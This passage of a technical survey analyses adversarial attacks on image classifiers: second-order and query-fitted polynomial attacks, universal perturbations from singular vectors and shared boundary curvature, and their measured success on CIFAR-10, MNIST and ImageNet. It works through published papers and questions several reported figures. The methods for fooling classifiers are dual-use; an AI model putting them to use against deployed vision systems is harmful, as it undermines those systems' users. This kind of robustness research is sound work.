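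Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best perturbation in this example is $(\varepsilon, \pm\varepsilon)$, with a gain of $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2$. Curvature helps at every budget because changing the second pixel doesn't limit how much the first can change. But in general this version is much harder to solve. Ma and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. If $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, a corner of the box is optimal, but for a CIFAR-10 image the box has $2^{3072}$ corners.

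They therefore replace the box with the smallest ball that contains it, which has radius $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ for $d$ pixel values. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the radius is 1.74. That ball includes perturbations that change a single value by more than the full pixel range of 1, so the maximum over the ball can be much larger than the maximum over the box.

### How much curvature the network has

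A ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear, so their Hessian at any single image is zero or undefined. A local quadratic model of the scores therefore adds nothing to the linear one. The Hessian's average over Gaussian inputs, however, usually isn't zero.

The cross-entropy loss still curves, because it passes the scores through a softmax to turn them into probabilities. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the scores, with one row per class, and $p$ the vector of class probabilities, then within one linear piece

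$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues and, with ten classes, at most nine positive ones. With two classes it becomes $p_1p_2\,ww^\top$, where $w$ is the gradient of the difference between the scores. The loss gradient is also a multiple of $w$, so the second-order solution is the same as the $\ell_2$ gradient step. With more classes, the quadratic term can turn the step towards a different class boundary, but it still uses only the gradients of the scores at the clean image.

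The loss gradient and Hessian both become small when the network is confident in the correct class. For a two-class linear classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient is $0.01w$ up to sign and the Hessian is $0.0099\,ww^\top$. Ma and colleagues derive these expressions and warn that a Taylor model built at a confidently classified image can poorly predict the loss elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

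Tramèr and colleagues avoided the zero Hessian by replacing ReLU with the smooth function tanh in an MNIST network. The entries of the loss's Hessian were still small, and the second-order solution pointed almost exactly along the gradient. Its transfer rate to a second network was 95%, the same as they report for the fast gradient method.

They also searched for further attacks perpendicular to the earlier ones by projecting the earlier directions out of both $g$ and $H$ and solving the problem again. The best second solution did not fool the source network, so the method found only one adversarial direction per image.

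Another of the paper's methods found an average of 44.28 perpendicular adversarial directions on a ReLU source network, and 24.87 of them transferred. Each had a component along the gradient. The second-order search's first solution used almost the whole gradient, leaving only curvature to drive the next one, and curvature alone was too weak to cause an error on this network.

### Second-order attacks measured against PGD

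Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) tested a second-order attack on larger networks in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to maximise the quadratic model. Each iteration computes $g + Hv$, the gradient of the quadratic model at the current perturbation $v$. It then finds the point $s$ within the budget that lies furthest in that direction and replaces $v$ with a weighted average of $v$ and $s$. This average stays within the budget, so the algorithm needs no projection.

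They never store the Hessian. Two gradients give the product they need:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + hv) - \nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

Their training experiments used $h$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If $v$ has length equal to the perturbation budget, the finite difference compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient near the budget's edge. On a ReLU network, this includes the effect of any kinks between those two points, which the exact Hessian does not capture.

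Three iterations of this attack take four forward and backward passes through the network. In a comparison using $\ell_2$ budgets on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, the attack did as well as ten steps of PGD or slightly better against networks trained for robustness, but it was much weaker against standard networks. On robust networks, it therefore saves computation but is only slightly stronger, and a longer PGD run with several random starts might remove that advantage.

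Tsiligkaridis and Roberts explain the pattern by how smooth the loss is. Let $L_A$ be the highest loss within the budget and $L_Q$ the loss at the point that maximises the quadratic model. For a loss with three continuous derivatives, they prove

$$|L_A - L_Q| \le 2\varepsilon\|g\|_q + 2\varepsilon^2\|H\|_{p,q} + \tfrac13\varepsilon^3 M,$$

where $M$ bounds the third derivatives, $p$ denotes the norm of the budget, and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The first term alone is twice the entire gain of the linear model, so the bound predicts little. But the first two terms are unnecessary. The quadratic model is no higher at the true worst point than at its own maximum, so any shortfall in the real loss must come from the third-order remainders at those two points. Together these remainders contribute at most $\tfrac13\varepsilon^3M$.

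This tighter bound supports their explanation because the shortfall now depends only on how quickly the curvature changes. The bound still assumes that the attack finds the exact maximum of the quadratic model, which three iterations only approximate, and that the network is smoother than ReLU networks are.

In *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) report a larger advantage. Their attack repeatedly steps along $H^{-1}g$, which they approximate with a combination of $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and further products. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 42.86% under PGD, 40.59% under AutoAttack (a widely used set of four attacks from Croce and Hein, 2020) and 38.19% under their attack.

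The quadratic model doesn't explain this success. Setting its derivative to zero gives $-H^{-1}g$, which is a minimum when all eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $H$ are positive. Stepping along $H^{-1}g$ instead raises the loss, but its components in the eigenbasis of $H$ are $g_i/\lambda_i$, so it gives more weight to low-curvature directions, while the best perturbation gives more to high-curvature ones. With $g = (1, 1)$, $H = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the best perturbation raises the modelled loss by 3.13, the gradient step by 2.66, and a step of the same length along $H^{-1}g$ by only 1.80.

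Some of the reported comparisons may also combine results from different networks. For the network trained against PGD, the accuracies on clean images, under FGSM and under PGD match Ma and colleagues' to two decimal places, although Ma and colleagues used a smaller network. In Qian and colleagues' MNIST results, four figures for a network trained with SOAR equal Ma and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10. One component of AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' network to 38.99%. If the PGD figure comes from that network, an advantage of less than one percentage point would remain.

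### Gains in training under stronger tests

A second-order model can also help train a more robust network, even if it doesn't give a stronger attack. SOAR (second-order adversarial regularisation) adds a penalty based on an upper bound for the quadratic model's maximum. Ma and colleagues compute this penalty one PGD step away from each clean training image, because computing it at the clean image led to networks with nearly 100% confidence and almost no curvature left to penalise.

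Under 20-step PGD, the SOAR network kept 56.06% accuracy, compared with 42.86% for a network given ordinary adversarial training. Ma and colleagues then applied the components of AutoAttack. One of them, targeted APGD-DLR, is a form of PGD that maximises a normalised difference between scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. It reduced the SOAR network's accuracy to 18.25% and the adversarially trained network's to 38.99%. A network trained with a penalty based only on the linear model kept 27.56%, more than the SOAR network, although it had kept only 32.28% under PGD.

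SOAR had therefore mainly made the network resistant to attacks on the cross-entropy loss. Ma and colleagues suggest that the network may partly mask its gradients, so PGD misses existing adversarial examples. An earlier test with SimBA, an attack that uses only queries, had not revealed the problem because the SOAR network kept 68.57% accuracy, compared with 47.27% for the adversarially trained network.

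Tsiligkaridis and Roberts penalise the rise in loss from the clean image to the point their quadratic attack finds. With a penalty weight of one, the clean loss plus the penalty equals the loss on the attacked image, so the method is adversarial training with an attack that needs less computation. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under ten-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 was 66.9%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary adversarial training. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the figures were 50.5% and 51.5%. The second-order method was faster, needing four passes per training batch instead of ten.

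Qian and colleagues later tested this method, along with training on their own second-order examples, against AutoAttack:

| Training method, as tested by Qian and colleagues | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 42.86% | 40.59% |
| Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's penalty | 49.56% | 39.27% |
| Qian and colleagues' second-order examples | 54.72% | 45.98% |

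The penalty no longer outperforms adversarial training under AutoAttack. Training on second-order examples keeps an advantage of about five percentage points, but the matching figures make that result unreliable until someone repeats the comparison on networks trained and tested in the same way.

### Polynomials fitted to query answers

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still fit a local polynomial to the network's answers. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, did this with BOBYQA, a general optimisation algorithm whose name stands for bound optimisation by quadratic approximation. The attacker submits altered copies of an image, computes a targeted loss from the returned class scores, and fits

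$$m(p) = a + c^\top p + \tfrac12\,p^\top M p$$

so that it matches the observed losses. The next query goes to the point that minimises the model within a region where the attacker trusts it.

A full quadratic in $n$ variables has $1 + n + n(n+1)/2$ coefficients, and each query supplies one equation, so fitting one for a CIFAR-10 image would take 4,723,201 queries. BOBYQA can work with fewer by choosing, among the quadratics that match the query results, the one whose matrix $M$ differs least from the previous quadratic's. Ughi and colleagues also work on 50 variables at a time, starting with the regions of highest contrast. On large images, each variable changes a whole block of pixels.

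Even for 50 variables, a full quadratic requires 1,326 queries. A quadratic without products of different variables requires 101, and a linear model requires 51. In a test on an MNIST image, the quadratic without products did no better per round than the linear model and needed more queries to start. Ughi and colleagues therefore set $M$ to zero in their main experiments, so the algorithm's reported successes come from linear models, despite its name.

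These linear models usually led the search to a corner of the allowed box within five steps. FGSM would also go to a corner with the exact gradient, because a linear function on a box always has a maximum and a minimum at corners. Two competing attacks, Square and Parsimonious, use no model and search among the corners directly.

In the first comparison, BOBYQA did better at small budgets. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.02 and 3,000 queries, it succeeded 1.15 times as often as Square against a standard network and 1.59 times as often against a defended one. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) used a larger network, ResNet50, for a second comparison. With a budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Square succeeded in 97% of attacks, Parsimonious in 94% and BOBYQA in 88%.

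On the same dataset with a budget of only 0.005, Square again did best, so BOBYQA's earlier advantage did not hold for this network. On ImageNet, BOBYQA led Square by a factor of 1.42 at the smallest budget. It was also the strongest at small budgets when the attacker could change only 1,000 high-contrast pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Ughi and colleagues attribute this CIFAR-10 result to the linear model's greater accuracy over short distances.

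### Why one linear step can be enough

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, prove that a single gradient step fools almost every large network with random weights. In the two-layer case, the network is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\psi(w_i^\top x), \qquad w_i \sim N(0, I/d), \quad a_i \sim N(0, 1/m),$$

and the sign of $f$ is the predicted class. The input has $d$ entries and length $\sqrt d$. As $d$ and the width $m$ grow, a suitable step along the gradient flips the sign with probability approaching one, while the length of the step becomes negligible relative to the input.

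For ReLU, the output and the gradient's length both have a mean square of about 1/2, so the linear model puts the decision boundary at a typical distance of about 1, whatever the input dimension $d$. An input with 784 entries has length 28, so reaching the boundary takes a change of about 3.6% of that length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the figure is about 0.26%.

The linear model remains accurate over that distance because no single hidden unit changes much. The step moves each pre-activation by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$, while the pre-activations are of order 1, so few ReLUs switch on or off. The small shifts are correlated with the output weights, so their effects add up and reverse the sign of the output. Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the gradient, which is sufficient for the attack. Their result covers networks of any width and many activation functions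 besides ReLU.

The theorem assumes random weights, as in a network before training, so it doesn't guarantee the same for a trained classifier. In Ma and colleagues' tests on a trained network, a single FGSM step caused errors on most images, but PGD reduced accuracy by 21 percentage points more.

### Local and global attacks side by side

The success rates below are comparable only where the network, budget and measure match. Accuracy is that of the attacked network, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. An empty cell means no measurement was reported.

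| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Budget | New perturbation for each image? | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, tested by Ma and colleagues | Gradients | 1 gradient per image | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Yes | CIFAR-10 accuracy 21.59% (standard network), 50.96% (adversarially trained) |
| PGD, tested by Ma and colleagues | Gradients | 20 gradients per image | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Yes | 0.14% and 42.86% on the same networks |
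| DeepFool | Gradients of all class scores | Several gradients per step | None, seeks the smallest change | Yes | |
| Second-order Taylor model, Tramèr and colleagues | Gradient and Hessian | | $\ell_2$ | Yes | 95% transfer rate on MNIST |
| Frank–Wolfe on the quadratic model, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | Gradients | 4 passes per image | $\ell_2$, several sizes | Yes | Equal to PGD or slightly better on robust networks, much weaker on standard ones |
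| Steps along $H^{-1}g$, Qian and colleagues | Gradients | Many gradients per step | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Yes | CIFAR-10 accuracy 38.19% (adversarially trained), a doubtful figure |
| Linear model fitted to queries, Ughi and colleagues | Class scores | Up to 1,000 queries per image | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | Yes | 88% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 |
| Projection from the linear approximant, Belrose and Rigg | Weights and input statistics | One computation for all images | None | No, the same ten directions | MNIST accuracy close to chance |
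| Eigenvector masks for bilinear networks, Pearce and colleagues | Weights | One computation for all images | | No, the same mask | Larger fall in MNIST accuracy than with shuffled masks |
| Eigenvectors of a fitted quadratic, used on a ReLU network | Weights and input statistics | One computation for all images | | | |

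## One perturbation for many images, from averaged derivatives

FGSM and PGD use each local model to attack only one image. An attacker can instead combine the local models of many images and look for a single perturbation that works on all of them. This requires only derivatives at individual images, so it also works on deep ImageNet networks, to which Belrose and Rigg's closed-form conversion doesn't apply.

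Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that one very small perturbation can change an ImageNet network's predictions on many images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the prediction for an image, it uses DeepFool to find a small extra change that does, adds it, and projects the total back within the size limit. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced this search with a single linear algebra problem.

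### A power method for 64 images at once

Khrulkov and Oseledets attack a hidden layer instead of the class scores. If $h(x)$ is the layer's output and $J(x)$ its Jacobian, a small perturbation $r$ changes the output by about $J(x)\,r$. They look for the $r$ that makes these changes as large as possible over a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_b$:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty = \varepsilon}\; \sum_{j=1}^b \|J(x_j)\,r\|_q^q, \qquad \|z\|_q^q = \sum_i |z_i|^q.$$

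Stacking the Jacobians vertically gives a matrix $A$, and the sum becomes $\|Ar\|_q^q$. With $q = 2$ every unit's squared change counts equally, while a larger $q$ gives more weight to the units that change most. The main experiments use $q = 10$. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that a large disturbance in the layer will change the prediction.

The matrix is far too big to store. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, has 802,816 outputs. For 64 images, $A$ would have about 7.7 trillion entries and take up roughly 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore use a generalised power method, which only needs products with $A$ and its transpose. Each iteration computes

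$$r \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(A^\top \psi_q(Ar)\big), \qquad \psi_q(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1},$$

where $\psi_q$ acts on each entry separately. The product $Ar$ estimates how much $r$ changes each hidden unit on each image. The function $\psi_q$ emphasises the largest changes, and $A^\top$ carries them back to the pixels and adds them up over the images. The last step takes the sign, as in FGSM. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the product with $A^\top$, and differentiating that product once more supplies $Ar$.

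The objective never falls from one iteration to the next. Its gradient with respect to $r$ is $q\,A^\top\psi_q(Ar)$, so each iteration jumps to the corner of the box that maximises the objective's linear model. The objective is convex and lies above that model everywhere, so its value at the new corner is at least as high as before. The method can still stop at a corner that isn't the best one. Take $q = 2$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and

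$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $r = (1, -1)$ gives $Ar = (2, 3)$ and $A^\top Ar = (9, -4)$. This last vector has the same signs as $r$, so the iteration stops with an objective of 13. Starting from $(1, 1)$, it stops at once with an objective of 17.

With a single image and the loss in place of the hidden layer, $A$ has just one row, the gradient. The method then returns either the FGSM perturbation or its negative, because the objective ignores the sign of the change. (Khrulkov and Oseledets link FGSM to an $\ell_1$ constraint on $r$, but the sign step belongs to $\ell_\infty$.)

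### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations from 64 images and added them to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with $\varepsilon = 10$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They report the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. Unlike a transfer rate, this rate includes images that the network already misclassified without the perturbation.

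For each network they kept the perturbation from the layer that gave the highest fooling rate, and then tried it on the other two networks as well:

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on VGG-16 | On VGG-19 | On ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than their own perturbations did. The method therefore doesn't find the best perturbation even for the network whose derivatives it uses. One reason is that a larger change in a hidden layer doesn't always change more predictions. The singular value is the size of the layer's change per unit of $\varepsilon$. In VGG-19, the perturbation for the second pooling layer had a singular value of 785 and a fooling rate of 60%, while the one for the next convolutional layer had a singular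 value of 1,275 but a fooling rate of only 33%.

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the singular value could still be used to compare the robustness of different networks. They say VGG-19 generally has larger values than VGG-16, but VGG-16 has the larger value in all four layers for which they list both, even though its highest fooling rate is lower than VGG-19's.

The attack needs few images. Using 16 instead of 64 lowered the fooling rate on VGG-19 only to 56%, and changing $q$ to 5 raised it to about 63%. With 32 images and 30 iterations, the attack took roughly a minute to compute. Khrulkov and Oseledets also ran the earlier universal-perturbation algorithm on the same hardware. With 128 images, it took about ten minutes and reached a fooling rate of roughly 20%, while their own method had already levelled off near 63%. The earlier algorithm needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%, according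 to its published results. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose the layer and $q$ for their method after seeing which worked best, but this could hardly explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

Many of the perturbations look like dense patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets propose that they transfer because all three networks detect edges in their early layers, so adding false edges disrupts all three. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku, 2019) gives a more specific reason. The singular vectors of a linear convolutional layer are Fourier basis functions, which are regular wave patterns, and trained networks are sensitive to waves of particular frequencies. The layer's weights determine which frequencies have the most effect but don't change the singular vectors, so two networks can share sensitive directions partly because both use convolutions.

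### A sparse version with larger changes

In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) limit the number of pixels that the perturbation may change. After each multiplication by $A^\top$, their algorithm keeps the entries with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. The limit starts high and is lowered over the iterations, because the truncated method converges only from a narrow range of starting points. They used 256 images, changed 5% of the pixels, and allowed each change to be as large as the full pixel range.

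| Network | Dense attack, 10/255 | Sparse attack, 5% of pixels | Share of pixels at which the sparse attack matches the dense one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 50.1% | 94.6% | 0.37% |
| ResNet152 | 35.9% | 94.8% | 0.27% |
| DenseNet161 | 34.3% | 89.1% | 0.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 27.9% | 85.0% | 0.56% |
| ViT base (a transformer) | 26.0% | 52.5% | |
| EfficientNetB3 | 13.5% | 15.2% | |

The large advantage in the third column comes with a much larger perturbation. On a 224 by 224 image, the dense perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 15. Changing 5% of the pixels by the full range gives a length of 50 if each change affects one colour channel and 87 if it affects all three. Changing only 0.27% of the pixels gives a length between 12 and 20, close to the dense perturbation's, and the fooling rates on ResNet152 are then about equal. Sparsity therefore seems to help little at equal $\ell_2$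 length, though it leaves most of the picture untouched.

The size of the pixel changes may also explain much of the transfer. The sparse perturbation from EfficientNetB0, which looks like white noise, fooled that network on only 37% of images but fooled ResNet101 on 88%. The one from EfficientNetB3 fooled its own network on 15% and ResNet101 on 77%. ResNet101 may simply be sensitive to scattered pixels of extreme brightness. Applying the same number of random full-range changes would test this, but Kuvshinova and colleagues compare their attack only with other optimised ones.

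Dense perturbations mostly fooled networks other than the one they were computed from on 7% to 35% of images. The two exceptions were the perturbations from DenseNet161 and ResNet152, which each fooled InceptionV3 on about 90% of images. InceptionV3's own dense perturbation fooled it on only 28% of images, so the two higher figures need an independent check.

### When gradients cancel and when they add up

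The linear approximant also combines the derivatives of many images, but it averages them before looking for a direction. Let $J$ now be the Jacobian of the class scores and $\bar J$ its average. For inputs from a single Gaussian, $\beta^\top = \bar J$, so the singular directions $u_i$ of the coefficient matrix are the eigenvectors of $\beta\beta^\top = \bar J^\top \bar J$. The stacked method, with an $\ell_2$ budget, $q = 2$ and the scores as its layer, instead finds the leading eigenvector of the average of $J^\top J$. The two matrices are related by

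$$\mathbb{E}[J^\top J] = \bar J^\top \bar J + \mathbb{E}\big[(J - \bar J)^\top (J - \bar J)\big].$$

The last term measures how much the Jacobian varies from image to image. If the network is linear, this term is zero and both methods find the same direction. If a pixel raises a score on half of the images and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its effect cancels out in $\bar J$ but remains in $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$.

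For example, let a classifier predict the sign of $f(x) = x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent normal inputs with mean zero and standard deviations 2 and 1. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, whose average is zero. The linear approximant is therefore constant and offers no direction to attack. But

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the stacked method chooses to change $x_2$. Subtracting 1 from $x_2$ flips the prediction whenever $x_2$ lies between 0 and 1, which happens on 34% of inputs. Subtracting 1 from $x_1$ flips only 19%. The change to $x_2$ raises $f$ on half of the inputs it flips and lowers it on the other half, and this is why the average gradient misses it.

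A quadratic approximant can recover the lost direction. For Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, its gradient is $\bar g + \bar H(x - \mu)$, where $\bar g$ and $\bar H$ are the average gradient and Hessian of the original score. The average of this gradient times its transpose is

$$\bar g\,\bar g^\top + \bar H\,\Sigma\,\bar H.$$

In the example, this equals the matrix above. For a network that isn't quadratic, the true average also contains the part of the gradient's variation that no linear function of $x$ can explain. An attacker with a fitted quadratic could therefore estimate the stacked direction without computing gradients at any image. The MNIST classifier would be a good test, because one can compute both the estimate and the true value there.

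Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, use the same kind of matrix, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top]$, where $L$ is the loss. They emphasise that its leading eigenvector depends on what the network responds to, whereas principal component analysis finds the directions in which the images vary most. For example, if inputs vary mostly along $(1, 1)$ and the function is $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, moving along the first principal component does not change the function's value.

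Both the eigenvector and its negative maximise the average squared change predicted by the linear model, but one of them may change many more predictions. Cui and colleagues therefore try both signs and keep the better one. They then recompute the eigenvector at the perturbed images whose predictions haven't changed, and repeat. This gave a success rate around 20% higher than existing methods. On VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the eigenvector did much better than a random vector, so the size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain the effect.

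Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove when such eigenvectors should work. For a binary classifier, they rescale each gradient to length one and compute the covariance matrix of these directions. Let $s_k$ be the sum of its $k$ largest eigenvalues. The squared length of a gradient direction's projection onto the leading $k$ eigenvectors is at most 1 and has an average of at least $s_k$. By Markov's inequality, the share of images for which this projection is shorter than $\alpha$ is therefore at most

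$$\frac{1 - s_k}{1 - \alpha^2}.$$

If ten eigenvectors give $s_{10} = 0.8$, the gradients of at least 73% of images have at least half their length in that ten-dimensional subspace. For these images, where the classifier is close to linear, an attacker confined to the subspace can reach the decision boundary with a perturbation at most twice the usual size. For $k > 1$, the attacker may choose a different perturbation in the subspace for each image. The theorem applies to a single fixed direction only if $k = 1$, and even then some images may need the opposite sign.

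### Curvature that many images share

The sign problem is clearest for a linear classifier with two equally common classes. Moving every image in the same direction can push one class across the boundary, but it pushes the other class further away. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), later published as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*, argues that curved boundaries remove this limit.

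They first analyse flat boundaries, assuming that every image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary point and that the boundary normals all lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. They prove that some vector $v$ of length $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ changes the prediction on a fraction $1 - \delta$ of images, if the attacker can choose between $v$ and $-v$ for each image. A linear classifier with ten classes has $m = 9$, so the bound gives a length of about 10 for half of the images and 49 for 90% of them. Random noise on a CIFAR-10 image needs a length of around $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, so the bound is hardly better than noise at high fooling rates.

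Now suppose the boundary bends around the image. Consider the plane that contains the image, its nearest boundary point at distance 1, and the direction $v$, which is perpendicular to the line between them. If the region with the current label lies inside a disc of diameter $D$ that touches the boundary at that nearest point, then a step of length

$$t = \sqrt{D - 1}$$

along $v$ reaches the edge of the disc, and any longer step leaves the region. With $D = 26$, a step of 5 is enough. With a flat boundary, no step along $v$ would ever be. The disc is symmetric, so $v$ and $-v$ work equally well, just as the image-independent gain $\lambda c^2$ in a bilinear network is the same for both signs. If the boundary curves this way along $v$ for most images, $v$ is a universal perturbation.

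To find perturbations that each work on many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 images and LeNet, a small convolutional network. They moved each image to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where two class scores tie, and computed the Hessian of the difference between those scores along the boundary. They then averaged the 100 Hessians and kept the leading eigenvectors of the average. Random vectors from the span of these eigenvectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, at one fifth of the length that random noise would need to fool it on most images. Their earlier algorithm performed comparably but required at least 2,000 images.

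Random vectors from the subspace that best contains the boundary normals, used as a first-order comparison, fooled LeNet much less often. This result supports the role of curvature, but random sampling isn't the strongest first-order attack. Khrulkov and Oseledets optimise a direction instead of drawing it at random, and none of these experiments compared the two methods on the same network with the same budget.

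The evidence that networks share curved directions is geometric. The subspaces for LeNet and Network-in-Network, another convolutional architecture, contain directions that nearly coincide. On ImageNet, the boundary of VGG-16 usually curves the same way along a direction computed from CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that this explains why universal perturbations transfer, but they don't report how often vectors from one network's subspace fool the other.

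Perturbations computed for single images also lie partly in the shared directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) projected such perturbations onto the 200 most curved directions. The projection kept 0.64 of their length for LeNet and 0.60 for Network-in-Network, compared with 0.25 for random noise. These 200 directions make up less than 7% of the dimensions but contain about 40% of each perturbation's squared length.

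### The same directions in classification and attack

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked whether networks also use the curved directions to classify ordinary images. For each class, they took images that the network assigned to other classes, moved them to the boundary with that class, and averaged the Hessians there. The eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues should then push images into the class, and those with the most negative eigenvalues should push them out.

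The class scores of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 behaved as predicted. In one example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a photograph of a deer changed the prediction to "frog", and other photographs responded in almost the same way. Subtracting the pattern usually had much the same effect as adding it. Moving images along directions with almost no curvature barely changed the scores.

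Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry arises because an object in a photograph, such as a bird against the sky, can be either darker or lighter than its background. They warn that networks trained on MNIST may respond differently to a pattern and its negative, because MNIST digits always have the same contrast. If a score rises on both sides of a typical image, its gradients largely cancel when averaged. A linear approximant could therefore miss important directions in a photograph classifier, even though deleting the approximant's ten directions was enough to disable the MNIST network.

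To test classification, Jetley and colleagues did the opposite of that deletion and kept only a chosen subspace of each image. The networks often retained most of their accuracy, on both training and test images, with a relatively small number of highly curved directions per class, but retained much less with the same number of flat directions. The curved directions therefore contain information that generalises to new images, and an attack along them exploits information the network needs for classification.

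Jetley and colleagues then found they didn't need the Hessians. They computed a DeepFool perturbation for every image, stacked the perturbations, and took the SVD of the result. Keeping only the leading singular vectors gave the same pattern of accuracies as keeping the most curved directions. The quadratic model explains why the two methods agree. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $\bar H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the term $\bar H\Sigma\bar H$ contributes $\lambda^2\,v^\top\Sigma v$ to the average squared slope along $v$. A direction with large curvature of either sign therefore has large gradients on many images, provided the images vary along it.

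The overlap suggests that a defence can't remove the vulnerable directions without losing accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet images. They computed DeepFool perturbations for the original network, then shrank each image and enlarged it again before classification, which removes fine detail. They also multiplied the perturbations by a constant.

| Images reduced to | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original perturbation | Perturbation × 2 | × 5 | × 10 |
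|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no reduction) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

DeepFool's perturbations only just cross the boundary, so even a slight alteration to the network can undo their effect. Shrinking the images to 200 pixels seemed to block two thirds of the attacks and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, but doubling the perturbation restored most of the successes. Even at ten times its original length, the perturbation was only about 2% as long as the image. Shrinking the images to 100 pixels offered more protection against enlarged perturbations but lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

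## Attacks between separately trained linear, quadratic and deep models

An attack on a polynomial can fool a network simply because both learned from similar data. To measure this effect, researchers can train the polynomial on labelled images instead of deriving it from the network's weights. Tramèr and colleagues did this on a version of MNIST containing only 3s and 7s.

### Shifting digits towards the other class

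Their simplest attack uses no model at all. Let $y$ be $+1$ for one digit and $-1$ for the other, and let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean images of the two classes. The perturbation is

$$r = -\varepsilon\,y\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}, \qquad \delta = \tfrac12(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The attack shifts every 3 by a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7, and shifts every 7 by the same distance in the opposite direction. Tramèr and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 4$, a little under half the norm of a typical digit image. They judge that the correct labels are still obvious, although some images show a faint trace of the other digit.

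| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so the shift leaves the quadratic model at chance and pushes the linear model and the fully connected network below it. The convolutional network is the most resistant, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images.

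The attack isn't the best one even against the linear model. The cosine between that model's weight vector and $\delta$ is 0.55, so a shift of length 4 moves an image only 2.2 towards the decision boundary, and the rest of the shift is parallel to it. Ignoring the clipping of pixels to their valid range, the 39% of images whose classification doesn't change are those that started more than 2.2 from the boundary. A gradient attack of the same length would have moved them the full 4.

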